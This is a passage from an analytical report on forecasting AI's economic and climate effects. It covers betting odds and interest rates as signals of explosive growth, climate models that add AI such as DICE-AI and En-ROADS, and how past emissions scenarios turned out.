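Bets are an appealing alternative to surveys because people lose money if they say things they don't believe. In August 2026, Moll bet that American GDP per person would not grow by 15% in any year through 2033. Another sceptic joined Moll's side, and the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet against them. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side put up $60,000 and Moll's side $240,000. Growth is measured from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession would not count, and AI systems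 do not count as people even if official statistics one day include them.

At these odds, both sides break even if the chance of such growth is 20%. MacAskill should accept the bet if he thinks the chance is higher than that, and Moll should if he thinks it is lower. The 20% is not anyone's estimate, because the odds would be the same whether MacAskill's estimate were 25% or 80%, and whether Moll's were 15% or 0.1%.

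Most of the surveyed economists would presumably side with Moll, since the typical economist gave only a 10% chance of growth above 5% a year in the late 2040s, a lower and later threshold than 15% by 2033. *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, also sides with Moll but accepts that both sides are sincere.

Even the 20% dividing line is right only if a dollar is worth the same whoever wins. An extra dollar might matter less in a country that has just become 15% richer in a year and may soon be much richer still. Suppose it is worth half as much. The $40,000 MacAskill could win from Moll would then be worth only $20,000 to him, against his stake of $10,000, so he would need a better than one-in-three chance of winning to make the bet worthwhile. Moll's loss would also matter half as much, so he could reasonably accept the bet even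 if he thought MacAskill had a 30% chance of winning.

Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet* describes a bet between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders on whether world output or energy use will exceed its previous peak by more than 30% in a single year before 2043. The blog's author wants to bet against Barnett too, but says, "I really hope I lose!" The sceptic's position is comfortable because losing the bet would mean living in a much richer world.

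Believers in explosive growth might have other reasons not to bet. If AI caused a catastrophe, they might never collect. They might also expect to earn more by buying shares in AI companies. If MacAskill won his bet, Moll would pay the winnings to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks, and the donation might come too late to do much good.

The August bet is also too small for its odds to work like a market price. It involves five people, and no third party holds the money, so the bet relies on their reputations. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) later reported different stakes and participants but the same four-to-one odds. A market price would have moved as people learned more about AI.

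### Long-term interest rates

Bond markets involve far more money, and interest rates should respond to expected growth. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, which pushes rates up. A common textbook rule puts this as:

interest rate after inflation ≈ impatience + θ × growth in consumption

Impatience is how much people prefer to consume sooner rather than later, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. With impatience at 1% and θ at 1, growth of 2% a year gives an interest rate of 3%, and growth of 15% gives 16%. Governments of rich countries have rarely paid more than a few per cent above inflation on long-term bonds. If the rule is roughly right, investors as a group have never confidently expected decades of explosive growth.

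However, investors could take explosive growth quite seriously without interest rates rising much. Suppose a bond that makes a single payment in thirty years yields 3% a year when investors are certain that growth will be 2%. If they see a 14% chance that growth will be 15% throughout the thirty years, the yield rises only to about 3.5%. The payment would be worth almost nothing today if growth were explosive, so the bond's price falls by roughly 14%. Spread over thirty years, that adds only half a percentage point to the annual yield. A 50% chance of explosive growth would raise the yield to about 5.3%.

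Government deficits, fears of inflation and heavy borrowing to build data centres can all move long-term interest rates by half a percentage point, so low rates can't show whether investors put the chance of explosive growth at 2% or 14%. Low rates are still good evidence that investors don't widely believe explosive growth is likely.

High rates would be ambiguous too, because rates could also rise if people expected AI to cause a catastrophe and saw little reason to save for the distant future. The rule depends on the consumption of the people who lend and borrow, which may grow much more slowly than GDP if most of the gains go to a few owners of AI companies.

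Investors who expect explosive growth can't easily correct the market. They could sell long-term bonds and wait for prices to fall, but holding that position would be expensive if other investors took ten years to change their minds.

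## Emissions and warming in models that include AI

Forecasts of warming start from forecasts of economic growth, so they depend on how much growth AI will bring, which is disputed. Most climate researchers have so far avoided this dispute by leaving AI out of their models. The few who include it get results ranging from slightly lower carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions than without AI to 0.8°C of extra warming by 2100.

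### From growth to warming

DICE, which the economist William Nordhaus created, is one of the simplest and best-known integrated assessment models. It treats the world as a single economy and repeats the same steps for every five-year period:

1. Capital, labour and technology produce output.
2. Producing it releases CO2. The amount per dollar depends on technology and climate policy.
3. The CO2 builds up in the atmosphere and warms the planet.
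4. Warming damages the economy. DICE puts the loss at 3.1% of output for warming of 3°C and 7.0% for 4.5°C.
5. People consume part of what remains and invest the rest in new capital and in cutting emissions.

Modellers can set climate policy themselves or have the model search for the carbon price that makes people best off in the long run.

Other integrated assessment models describe power plants, vehicles and factories in much more detail, but their users usually take projections of economic growth from another source, most often the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs). The first SSP describes sustainable growth and falling inequality, the second a continuation of current trends, the third rivalry between countries, the fourth widening inequality, and the fifth very fast growth powered by fossil fuels. Each includes projections of population and income to 2100. Modellers then add different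 climate policies, so the same SSP can lead to very different amounts of warming.

The SSPs are not forecasts, but Keywan Riahi, who coordinated their development, said in a Taipei Times (2025) article that the world has lately developed mostly along the lines of SSP3.

### AI and the SSPs

Carlsen, Nykvist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Chasing artificial intelligence in shared socioeconomic pathways* that AI could affect every driver in the SSPs and could soon make today's scenarios obsolete. Three of the four authors work at the Stockholm Environment Institute. In the institute's article *How will artificial intelligence influence climate science?* (Rylander, 2024), Carlsen says researchers might respond by giving up on long-term scenarios, replacing fixed storylines with a database of factors to combine as needed, or using AI to help build the scenarios.

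How much the SSPs' omission of AI matters depends on how AI affects growth, because the scenarios already cover a range of growth rates. In Ye and colleagues' projections, growth stays within that range if AI resembles earlier information technology, but exceeds all five SSPs if it resembles an industrial revolution. The existing scenarios can therefore cover a modest AI boom but not a transformative one.

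Researchers have begun to fill the gap. Carlsen and a co-author of the commentary helped Fan, Wilson and colleagues project how digital technology would spread in each storyline. Fan's group then added data centres in a June 2026 paper, *Data centre energy demand projections within shared socioeconomic pathways*, and says it was the first to do so. The group projects that data centres will use between 1,800 and 5,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2050.

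That range depends less on the choice of storyline than on whether data centres' efficiency improves as fast as demand grows. From 2010 to 2017 the two rose at about the same rate, so data centres' electricity use stayed almost flat. Since 2020 demand has grown faster than efficiency, and nobody knows which pattern will hold until 2050.

### Five ways AI could affect the climate

- Data centres use electricity, and making their chips and buildings causes further emissions.
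- AI can save energy elsewhere, for example by helping grid operators predict sunshine and wind.
- It can speed up the invention of better batteries, reactors or meat substitutes.
- It can make the economy grow faster, and a bigger economy usually emits more.
- It can help people adapt, for example through earlier flood warnings. This reduces the harm from warming but not the warming itself.

The fourth is easy to overlook, but it matters. Emissions equal output multiplied by emissions per dollar of output, so if output grows by 2% a year and emissions per dollar fall by 2% a year, total emissions stay flat. If AI raises growth to 4% a year and emissions per dollar still fall by 2%, emissions quadruple in 75 years.

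### How DICE-AI works

Ye and colleagues added AI to the 2023 version of DICE and named the result DICE-AI. They treat AI as a separate stock of capital, worth $0.95 trillion in 2020, and the model chooses how much of the world's output to invest in it. AI then changes the rest of the model in four places:

- **Growth.** AI raises TFP growth, though by less and less as new ideas become harder to find. It also lets machines do more of the work.
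- **Computing.** A dollar of AI capital causes more emissions than a dollar of other capital. Ye and colleagues put AI's emissions in 2020 at 220 million tonnes of CO2, including those from building the equipment.
- **Savings.** AI reduces emissions at no cost, by about 3 billion tonnes in 2035 and never by more than 10% of the total.
- **Adaptation.** AI reduces the damage from a given amount of warming by up to 42%.

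Emissions in each period are then:

emissions = (ordinary capital × its carbon intensity + AI capital × its carbon intensity) × (1 − AI's savings) × (1 − cuts from climate policy)

Carbon intensity here means emissions per dollar of capital.

The modellers ran the model with two outlooks for growth. The first resembles earlier information technology and makes income per head 14% higher in 2100 than it would be without AI. It uses half of one of Acemoglu's estimates of AI's effect on total factor productivity, which makes it very cautious. The second resembles an industrial revolution. The modellers calculate that three past industrial revolutions each multiplied the growth rate by between 2.1 and 2.5, and they assume AI will do much the same. Growth then reaches 4.1% a year in 2100, which is still far from explosive.

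There is little evidence for the second outlook, and some of it contradicts the first. Ye and colleagues count the digital revolution since 1970 as one of the three revolutions and credit it with doubling the growth rate, but they base the first outlook on the view that information technology had only a modest effect on long-run growth.

The table shows CO2 emissions in 2100 under weak climate policy, in billions of tonnes. The savings are the difference between the other figures.

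| | AI like information technology | AI like an industrial revolution |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions without AI | 61.8 | 61.8 |
| Added by a larger, more automated economy | 12.8 | 21.2 |
| Added by computing | 9.9 | 40.4 |
| Saved by AI | −8.3 | −12.3 |
| Total | 76.2 | 111.1 |

The second outlook's 80% rise in yearly emissions adds only 0.8°C of warming by 2100 because warming depends on all the CO2 emitted up to that point, and most of the extra growth comes late. If climate policy stayed weak after 2100, warming would eventually peak at 5.4°C without AI, 6.4°C in the first outlook and 6.9°C in the second.

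The second outlook's figure for emissions from computing looks too high, at roughly what the whole world now emits from fossil fuels. Even generating 5,000 TWh, the top of Fan and colleagues' range for 2050, would cause only about 2.3 billion tonnes of emissions if electricity were as dirty as it was around 2020. The two figures are not directly comparable, because DICE-AI's is for fifty years later and includes building the equipment. But DICE-AI also assumes that AI's carbon intensity falls no faster than the rest of the economy's after 2050. If data centres switched to clean power sooner, the extra warming would be smaller.

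### What the random draws cover

Ye and colleagues ran DICE-AI 2,000 times, randomly varying only three inputs: how much AI helps people adapt, how quickly AI's carbon intensity falls, and how much AI saves. They shaded the range that contained the middle 90% of results.

Ye and colleagues did not vary the growth outlook or climate policy within these runs. They also fixed the model's sensitivity to CO2 at 3°C of eventual warming for each doubling of CO2 in the air, although climate scientists consider anything from 2.5°C to 4°C likely. The shaded range is therefore much narrower than the real uncertainty about warming, and someone who looked only at the graph could easily mistake it for the full uncertainty. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the choice between the two outlooks is a deeper source of uncertainty than the inputs they tested.

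### The effect of a carbon price

A carbon price makes it more expensive to emit, so firms switch to cleaner energy and growth no longer has to bring more emissions. DICE-AI gives these figures for the highest warming reached by 2100:

| Climate policy | No AI | AI like information technology | AI like an industrial revolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 3.4°C | 3.5°C | 4.2°C |
| Carbon price that best balances costs and damage | 2.6°C | 2.8°C | 3.3°C |
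| 2°C limit | 2.0°C | 2.0°C | 2.0°C |

In the industrial outlook, moving from weak policy to a 2°C limit lowers warming by 2.2°C. AI changes warming by at most 0.8°C under weak policy, and not at all if governments enforce the limit. A forecaster who is right about AI but misjudges climate policy could therefore be badly wrong about warming.

In the model, AI raises the cost of cutting emissions enough to meet the limit. The world would spend $9.8 trillion a year on this in 2050 in the industrial outlook, compared with $3.2 trillion without AI, though the world would also be richer with AI. The best share of output to invest in AI in 2100 rises from 5.1% under weak climate policy to 12.7% under the limit, because less climate damage makes the investment more worthwhile.

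The middle row of the table is less certain than it looks, because the best carbon price depends on how much damage warming does. When Ye and colleagues tried two other published damage estimates, the best policy in the industrial outlook allowed 2.0°C of warming by 2100 with one and 4.5°C with the other.

The damage estimate also determines whether AI's benefits exceed the climate damage it causes. If AI resembles information technology and policy stays weak, that damage offsets about a fifth of the benefits in the main version of the model. It offsets 5% with the lower damage estimate and 106% with the higher one, which would leave the world worse off than without AI. Better forecasts of AI would not reduce this uncertainty, because it comes from the damage estimate.

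### Growth and data centres in other models

Sterman and Turliuk (2026) also conclude, in *The Net Climate Impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, that growth matters more than data centres. They used En-ROADS, a climate simulator that anyone can run online. Its developers, Climate Interactive and MIT, added AI only in July 2026. Before then, Climate Interactive told users to approximate AI's electricity use by making buildings and industry less efficient in the model.

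MIT Sloan's *Will AI derail global climate goals?* (2026) uses the En-ROADS climate model to project that data centres will add about 0.1°C of warming by 2100. If AI also makes the world economy 25% larger, warming rises from 3.3°C to 3.6°C. Economic growth adds more warming than data centres do because it means more travel, building and manufacturing, while data centres cause only about 0.5% of CO2 emissions from energy today and so grow from a small base. Making AI four times as energy-efficient would barely reduce warming, partly because people use more AI when it is cheaper.

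The two models differ more than their conclusions suggest. Data centres matter little in En-ROADS, but in DICE-AI's industrial outlook, computing adds almost twice as much to emissions in 2100 as the larger economy does. These two effects are hard to separate, though, because AI capital grows large enough to add this much only in an economy that AI has made much richer.

In a third study, *Digitalisation and AI impacts on energy transitions and climate targets*, Wilson, Krey and colleagues find that the use of digital technology in transport and buildings creates about five times as much emissions risk as data centres do. In their worst case, cheap ride-hailing draws people away from buses and trains. In their best case, people share electric vehicles, and software matches electricity use to the supply of sun and wind. The world generates about twice as much electricity in 2050 in the worst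 case as in the best. Emissions differ between the two cases about as much as they do across the SSPs.

### An expert elicitation to 2040

*Artificial intelligence drives divergent emission futures* reports the views of 17 experts, 12 of whom took part in workshops and surveys. They estimated how much AI would change electricity use, travel, the cost of clean energy and several other things by 2040. The researchers built four scenarios from low, middle and high values for each (the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles), then calculated emissions with an integrated assessment model.

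| Change due to AI by 2040 | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's electricity use, as a share of all electricity used in 2024 | 3.2% | 10.4% | 26.9% |
| Cost of renewable energy | −1.7% | −16.3% | −40.2% |
| Cost of nuclear power | −0.65% | −7% | −18.5% |
| Demand for passenger transport | −16.3% | +21.8% | +80.7% |
| Efficiency of fossil fuel extraction | +5.2% | +11.0% | +55.3% |

Total CO2 emissions up to 2040 range from 1.4% below to 11% above a baseline without AI. The largest increase far exceeds the largest decrease, even though renewable energy becomes 40% cheaper in two of the four scenarios. Part of the reason is probably that power plants and vehicles last for decades, so cheaper clean energy has little time to replace them by 2040. The experts also thought AI was more likely to increase travel than to reduce it, and that it would help companies extract oil and gas.

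These effects would change warming only slightly. The world emits roughly 40 billion tonnes of CO2 a year, so an extra 11% over fifteen years is about 66 billion tonnes. At the usual estimate of 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes, that adds 0.03°C. The elicitation can't be compared directly with figures for 2100, because by then a faster-growing economy would have had sixty more years to add to total emissions.

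The four scenarios also don't show how likely any result is. Each sets several inputs to their low or high values at once. Such combinations would be rare if the inputs were independent, but more common if fast AI progress pushes many of them in the same direction.

### An AI sector in GCAM

Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity*, added AI computing to GCAM, one of the detailed integrated assessment models. Their results cover only the United States and don't include a figure for warming. They calculate AI's electricity use in two parts:

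electricity = amount of computation × electricity per unit of computation

In their baseline, AI uses about 830 TWh in 2050, or 10% of American electricity. The baseline assumes that computing never becomes more efficient, but they report that the energy efficiency of AI chips has been improving by a factor of about 1.3 a year. At that rate, a unit of computation would need about 1/700 as much electricity after 25 years. Even when they assumed that rapid improvement would stop in 2035, AI's electricity use fell so low that they considered the result implausible. The 830 TWh figure is therefore a reference point for comparing assumptions rather than a forecast of AI's electricity use.

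The amount of computation in the model depends mainly on income. In the baseline, demand for AI rises by 2.5% for every 1% rise in income, so doubling income multiplies demand by 5.7. Raising the 2.5% to 3.5% increases mid-century electricity use by about 150%. Nobody has measured how demand for AI responds to income over decades, and Kim and colleagues chose their values partly from studies of other services.

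The price of AI services matters far less. Varying how strongly users respond to it changes electricity use by no more than 5%. A carbon price would therefore do little to reduce AI's electricity use, but it could change how power companies generate that electricity.

In this version of GCAM, economic growth increases the use of AI, but the model leaves out AI's effect on growth, which Sterman and Turliuk consider the most important effect. The study can still help predict the load on the power grid.

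### Estimates of large savings

In *Green and intelligent*, Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025) estimate that AI could cut emissions in three sectors by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent a year by 2035. They expect data centres to add 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes, so if both estimates are right, the savings in those sectors would exceed all of AI's direct emissions.

| Sector | What AI does | Yearly savings by 2035 (billion tonnes) |
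|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Gets up to 20% more output from solar and wind | 1.8 |
| Meat and dairy | Makes substitutes tastier and cheaper | 0.9–3.0 |
| Cars and vans | Encourages sharing and improves batteries | 0.5–0.6 |

Two AI companies had sponsored or co-written similar estimates before. Microsoft and the consultancy PwC put the possible cut at 1.5% to 4% of emissions by 2030, and Google and the Boston Consulting Group put it at 5% to 10%. Stern and colleagues criticise these studies for not fully disclosing their methods, and explain their own in more detail. They rated each low-carbon product on how affordable, attractive and accessible it is. They then estimated how far AI would improve the ratings, and used how similar products had spread in the past to estimate sales from the ratings.

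More than half of the 5.4 billion tonnes at the top of their range comes from meat and dairy substitutes, which would have to reach 27% to 50% of the market by 2035, compared with 8% to 14% without AI. That would be an unusually fast change in what people eat. The gain from solar and wind also seems optimistic, because the weather largely determines how much a panel or turbine can produce. The International Energy Agency, cited by Ye and colleagues, estimates a saving of 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035, excluding breakthroughs. That is slightly less than the maximum Stern and colleagues expect data centres to add.

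Stern and colleagues acknowledge that they also leave out faster growth and the extra consumption that cheaper goods encourage. Ye and colleagues calculate that AI would have to cut the carbon intensity of the whole economy by about 28% to cancel the emissions it adds in the cautious outlook, and by about 90% in the industrial one. Stern and colleagues' highest estimate is a cut of about 24% in three sectors that produce roughly half of all emissions, or about 12% overall. AI could cut emissions more after 2035, but the cuts would have to be far larger to offset an industrial revolution under weak climate policy.

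Sterman responds to hopes of this kind by arguing that AI raises emissions now, while inventions take years to get from the laboratory to worldwide use. Even if later cuts made up for the rise, he says, "Greenland and Antarctica aren't going to magically re-freeze". This is a good argument about irreversible damage, but a weaker one about warming in 2100, because AI's emissions are still small. If AI added a billion tonnes of emissions a year for fifteen years and then saved three billion a year, the savings would offset the added emissions in five years.

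A new source of clean energy may replace other clean energy. Walsh's *Can AI's climate benefits outweigh its costs?* describes how Sterman tested this in En-ROADS by assuming that AI halves the cost of new nuclear plants. In the simulation, nuclear power grew much faster and displaced many coal and gas plants, but it also displaced wind and solar, so the benefit to the climate was negligible.

### Why the results differ in size and sign

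| Study | Covers | Does AI speed up growth? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | World to 2100 | Yes | 0.1°C or 0.8°C of extra warming under weak policy |
| Sterman and Turliuk | World to 2100 | Yes | 3.6°C of warming instead of 3.3°C if AI makes the economy 25% larger |
| *Artificial intelligence drives divergent emission futures* | World to 2040 | Not directly, but it changes demand for travel | Total CO2 from 11% above to 1.4% below baseline |
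| Kim and colleagues | United States to 2050 | No | About 10% of American electricity in the baseline |
| Stern and colleagues | Three sectors to 2035, plus all data centres | No | Savings larger than data-centre emissions |

Most of the disagreement comes from what each group includes. Stern and colleagues find that AI helps the climate because they count the emissions it saves and those from data centres, but not those from economic growth. Ye and colleagues find that AI harms the climate because they include growth, cap the savings at 10% of emissions and assume weak climate policy. Both could be right about the parts they model. Wilson and colleagues note that economists who project AI's effect on growth have generally not calculated the resulting emissions, and that detailed energy models don't yet include economy-wide effects. DICE-AI combines the two approaches, but only by reducing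 the whole energy system to a few equations.

None of these studies models AI that makes clean energy very cheap. In the elicitation's most optimistic scenarios, renewables become 40% cheaper, and Sterman's test halved the cost of nuclear power. In DICE-AI, AI cuts emissions by at most 10% at no cost and doesn't lower the cost of cutting the rest. If AI developed power and storage so cheap that owners of working coal plants found it profitable to close them, faster growth would speed up the replacement of fossil fuels instead of adding to emissions. Sterman's test doesn't rule this out, because halving the price of an expensive technology is a much smaller change.

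Explosive growth is missing too. If the economy grew 30% a year, it would be almost 14 times larger after ten years, and emissions per dollar would have to fall by 93% to keep total emissions constant. An economy that could build that fast might also be able to replace its whole energy system within the decade. Whether it did would depend on clean energy prices and climate policy, so a forecast of AI's capability alone can't show whether such a world would be warmer or cooler than one without AI.

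## How earlier climate and energy scenarios turned out

Every estimate of AI's effect on the climate starts from a projection of emissions without AI, and any error in that projection carries over into the estimate. Climate models have been good at calculating how much warming follows from given emissions, but economists and energy modellers have been much worse at projecting the emissions.

### Warming for given emissions

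The oldest climate projections date from the 1970s, so researchers can compare them with several decades of observed warming. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather and three co-authors did this for 17 projections in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020). Ten were consistent with the warming that followed, rising to 14 after they corrected for wrong assumptions about greenhouse gases and other outside influences on the climate. Most of the misses therefore came from these assumptions rather than from the models' physics.

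DICE, the model to which Ye and colleagues added AI, has a similar record. *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2023) compares the original 1992 version's projections for 2015 with later figures. The 1992 version projected a CO2 concentration of 399 parts per million, against 402 in the 2023 version, and its temperature projection was also close. But it projected industrial emissions of 42.3 billion tonnes, 16% too high. Part of its success was probably luck, because some other error must have offset this one unless the model underestimated earlier emissions.

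Barrage and Nordhaus call the history of DICE's output projections "a complete disaster". Part of the error comes from a change in how economists compare countries' incomes, and part from the widespread pessimism about growth in the 1980s. This record matters for DICE-AI because AI adds to emissions there mainly through a larger economy and through computing.

### The 2026 revision

Every six or seven years, climate modelling groups around the world run a shared set of emissions scenarios. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, relies on the results. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) describes the design of the newest set. The team released the emissions data in September.

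To compare the new set with older ones, Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, ran the highest scenario from each of the last four rounds through one simple climate model:

| Highest scenario | IPCC report | Warming by 2100 (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| A1FI | 2007 | 4.6°C (3.5 to 6.1) |
| RCP8.5 | 2013 | 4.9°C (3.7 to 6.5) |
| SSP5-8.5 | 2021 | 4.6°C (3.5 to 6.2) |
| High | next report | 3.3°C (2.6 to 4.4) |

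The climate model was the same each time, so the whole fall in projected warming comes from lower emissions. Annual CO2 emissions reach 126 billion tonnes by 2100 in SSP5-8.5 and 55 billion in the new High scenario. The Medium scenario, which keeps 2025 climate policies in place for the rest of the century, reaches 34 billion tonnes and 2.9°C.

The lowest scenario in the new set allows 310 billion tonnes of CO2 between 2024 and 2100, up from about 110 billion in the old set. The old scenario had assumed that emissions would fall rapidly from 2020, which did not happen. The earlier set was therefore too optimistic at its low end, as well as too pessimistic at its high end.

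Even the new figures changed while the team was preparing them. Roger Pielke, a political scientist who has long criticised how researchers use high scenarios, reports in *The Retreat Continues* (2026) that the High scenario's total fossil-fuel emissions up to 2100 fell from 4,349 billion tonnes in the April version to 3,438 billion in July's. The April figures were placeholders, but a cut of a fifth in three months suggests that nobody can say very precisely how high emissions could plausibly go.

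The modellers also revised the SSPs, the storylines of population and economic growth behind the scenarios. The middle storyline now has a billion more people in 2100, and income per person in most of the storylines is 10% to 25% lower than before. In Ye and colleagues' cautious outlook, AI raises income per person in 2100 by 14%, so an ordinary update of the growth assumptions can be as large as the effect of a modest AI boom.

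### Coal, solar power and batteries

Hausfather and Glen Peters pointed out in *Nature* in 2020 that the old highest-emissions scenarios generally assumed a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100. World coal use has levelled off. Solar power, wind power and batteries are now so cheap that, according to Hausfather, coal use would not reach those levels even if governments abandoned their climate policies.

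Modellers greatly underestimated how fast the cost of solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. In *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition* (2022), Way, Ives and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of the decline, all from integrated assessment models. The projections averaged 2.6% a year and none was as high as 6%, but the cost actually fell by 15% a year. Solar power therefore cost about 20% as much in 2020 as in 2010, whereas the average projection implied 77%.

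Projections of how much solar power the world would install were also too low. The energy researcher Auke Hoekstra compared the International Energy Agency's yearly outlooks with what happened. Year after year, the agency's main scenario showed annual installations staying roughly level, but they kept growing. The agency says its scenarios describe the results of given policies and are not forecasts, but anyone who used them as forecasts would have underestimated installations almost every time.

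The fall in costs could also stop. In the High scenario, Van Vuuren and colleagues combine a repeal of climate policies with slow progress in clean technology, and they suggest shortages of materials for solar panels and batteries as one possible cause of the slow progress. The world in this scenario burns considerably more fossil fuel than companies could extract from today's known reserves at current prices. The total is within estimates of what may exist underground, but extracting it would require new discoveries, higher prices or better technology.

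Cheaper clean energy explains only part of the revision. SSP5-8.5 is about 1.7°C warmer in 2100 than the path under current policies. Hausfather attributes about 0.7°C of that gap to real progress in cutting emissions; the rest exists because SSP5-8.5 was never a likely outcome.

### What it means for a scenario to fail

Many researchers described RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5 as "business as usual" and used them to estimate the effects of climate change, although the scenarios' designers did not issue them as predictions. Pielke says that tens of thousands of studies relied on scenarios now considered implausible, and that researchers need to reconsider them carefully. Hausfather writes that the highest scenarios were always worst-case estimates rather than likely outcomes, so part of the apparent fall in projections reflects a change in how researchers present scenarios.

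Both are partly right. World emissions have stayed within the range of the old set of scenarios, so by the usual test the set hasn't failed. But a range of 1.5°C to 4.7°C makes that test very easy to pass. A study that presented the top of the range as the expected future was wrong, even if it reproduced the scenario correctly.

This mistake was easier to make because the designers refused to give probabilities. RCP8.5 originally represented the top tenth of the scenarios that researchers had published by 2007. Sarofim, Smith and colleagues point out in *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* that nobody had designed those scenarios to be equally likely, so this never meant a 10% chance, though a reader could easily have thought it did.

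Van Vuuren and colleagues still give no probabilities because, they say, any estimate needs judgements that climate researchers disagree on. They do say that the High scenario should be less likely than the middle ones and is not business as usual. They also warn against treating Medium as the most likely outcome. Pielke expects some users to ignore the warning about High, and he is probably right, given how people used its predecessors.

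Extreme warming is still possible under lower emissions scenarios. *Scenarios for CMIP7*, an explainer from the Integrated Assessment Modeling Consortium (IAMC), states that warming could exceed 4°C by 2100 under the High scenario if the climate turns out to be unusually sensitive to CO2, or if land and oceans absorb less CO2 than expected.

### Attempts to add probabilities

One way to estimate probabilities is to extend past trends. Welch (2024), in *The IPCC Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs)*, splits emissions into three factors:

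emissions = population × income per person × emissions per dollar of income

The economist Ivo Welch takes population from United Nations forecasts and assumes that income per person and technology will keep changing at their average rates of recent decades, with random variation from year to year. This gives an income per person of about $75,000 in 2100, with a 99% range of $52,000 to $107,000. The original SSP5 has $139,000 and SSP3 has $21,000, both far outside the range. Considering all three factors together, Welch judges all five storylines implausible.

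His other complaint is that the storylines combine features that need not occur together. The fourth, for example, pairs high inequality with low costs of cutting emissions, and he sees no reason why one should imply the other. Readers who work back from emissions to storylines may wrongly conclude that low emissions require the sustainable society of the first storyline, when a breakthrough in clean technology could also produce them.

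Welch also expects far higher emissions than the new scenarios' designers do. His central estimate is 4,200 billion tonnes of CO2 from 2021 to 2100, and he considers anything below 3,000 billion very unlikely. The High scenario, which the designers consider barely plausible, totals about 3,900 billion over the same years. The Medium scenario, which follows current policies, totals about 2,900 billion.

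Welch's estimate is probably too high. Emissions per person have stayed near five tonnes a year for decades, but his method projects a rise to 6.4 tonnes by 2100. Because it uses only past trends, it gives little weight to the recent fall in the cost of solar power, and Welch concedes that clean energy could break the trend. The same method would almost rule out an AI industrial revolution, because it assumes that growth will continue much as before. It can show that a forecast departs from past trends, but not whether those trends are about to change.

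The main alternative is to ask experts. Sarofim and colleagues used 10,000 possible futures that the research institute Resources for the Future had built from expert estimates of population, economic growth and emissions per dollar. They ran these through about a thousand versions of a simple climate model. The median result is 17.3 billion tonnes of CO2 emissions in 2100 and 2.8°C of warming, with a 90% range of 1.7°C to 4.2°C.

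In these runs, yearly emissions in 2100 have only a 0.03% chance of exceeding those in SSP5-8.5. But there is a 0.5% chance that greenhouse gases will trap an extra 8.5 watts per square metre by then, the level the scenario is named after. This chance is higher because warming could weaken the natural absorption of CO2 or release more methane, and it rises to 7% by 2150. Sarofim and colleagues would therefore keep using very high scenarios for some purposes, such as estimating the damage from extreme warming.

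Assigning probabilities to emissions hasn't settled the dispute about them. The median of the expert-based futures is 2,490 billion tonnes from 2020 to 2100, about 40% below Welch's central estimate and low enough that he considers it very unlikely. The two methods rest on different assumptions about whether policy and technology will change faster than they have in the past, and no statistical technique can determine which assumption is right.

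### Whether the baseline matters more than AI

DICE-AI projects that emissions without AI would be 61.8 billion tonnes in 2100 under weak climate policy, compared with 34 billion in the new Medium scenario. Both projections are meant to show what happens if current policies continue.

The comparison is fair only if both figures count the same gases. Medium's figure is for CO2 from fossil fuels and land use. Ye and colleagues call their figure CO2 in the text, but a note to their graph refers to greenhouse gases in general. The 61.8 billion tonnes are almost certainly CO2 alone, because in the original model Barrage and Nordhaus report CO2 from industry and land together and calculate other gases separately.

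| Projection | CO2 emissions in 2100 (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|
| SSP5-8.5, the old top scenario | 126 |
| DICE-AI, AI like an industrial revolution | 111 |
| DICE-AI, AI like information technology | 76 |
| Welch, central estimate (6.4 tonnes × 10.35 billion people) | 66 |
| DICE-AI, no AI | 62 |
| High, the new top scenario | 55 |
| Medium, current policies | 34 |
| Sarofim and colleagues, median | 17 |

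The two baselines differ by 28 billion tonnes, about twice what AI adds if it resembles information technology (14 billion) and a little over half of what it adds if it resembles an industrial revolution (49 billion). If the DICE-AI figure did include other gases, removing them would lower it by about 11 billion tonnes and narrow the gap to 17 billion, still slightly more than AI adds in the information technology case.

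The results for warming are similar. Without AI, DICE-AI projects 3.4°C of warming by 2100, half a degree more than Medium, while AI adds 0.1°C or 0.8°C. The comparison with Medium is rougher here because the two figures come from different climate models and DICE measures warming from an earlier date.

DICE's baseline is high partly because the model doesn't represent solar panels or batteries. It lowers emissions per dollar of output at a rate the modellers set in advance, so cheaper clean energy affects the result only if they change that rate. The baseline is also sensitive to small changes in policy. In the April 2023 version, Barrage and Nordhaus assumed the world's average carbon price would rise by 1% a year, instead of the 2.5% in DICE-AI, and emissions reached 90 billion tonnes in 2100. The carbon price probably explains only part of the difference in emissions between the two versions,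 but both are meant to describe current policy.

A cleaner baseline also reduces AI's effect on emissions. If emissions per dollar in 2100 were 45% lower than DICE-AI assumes, both for AI and for everything else, emissions without AI would match the Medium scenario's 34 billion tonnes. AI that resembled information technology would then add about 8 billion tonnes instead of 14, and AI that resembled an industrial revolution would add about 27 billion instead of 49.

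In the second case, total emissions would be about 61 billion tonnes, almost exactly what DICE-AI projects without AI. An AI industrial revolution could thus push emissions above the 55 billion tonnes of the new High scenario, the top of the revised range, even if governments kept their current climate policies. This calculation assumes, perhaps too pessimistically, that faster growth would not speed up the switch to clean energy.

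## Geopolitical scenarios and the record of long-range political forecasts

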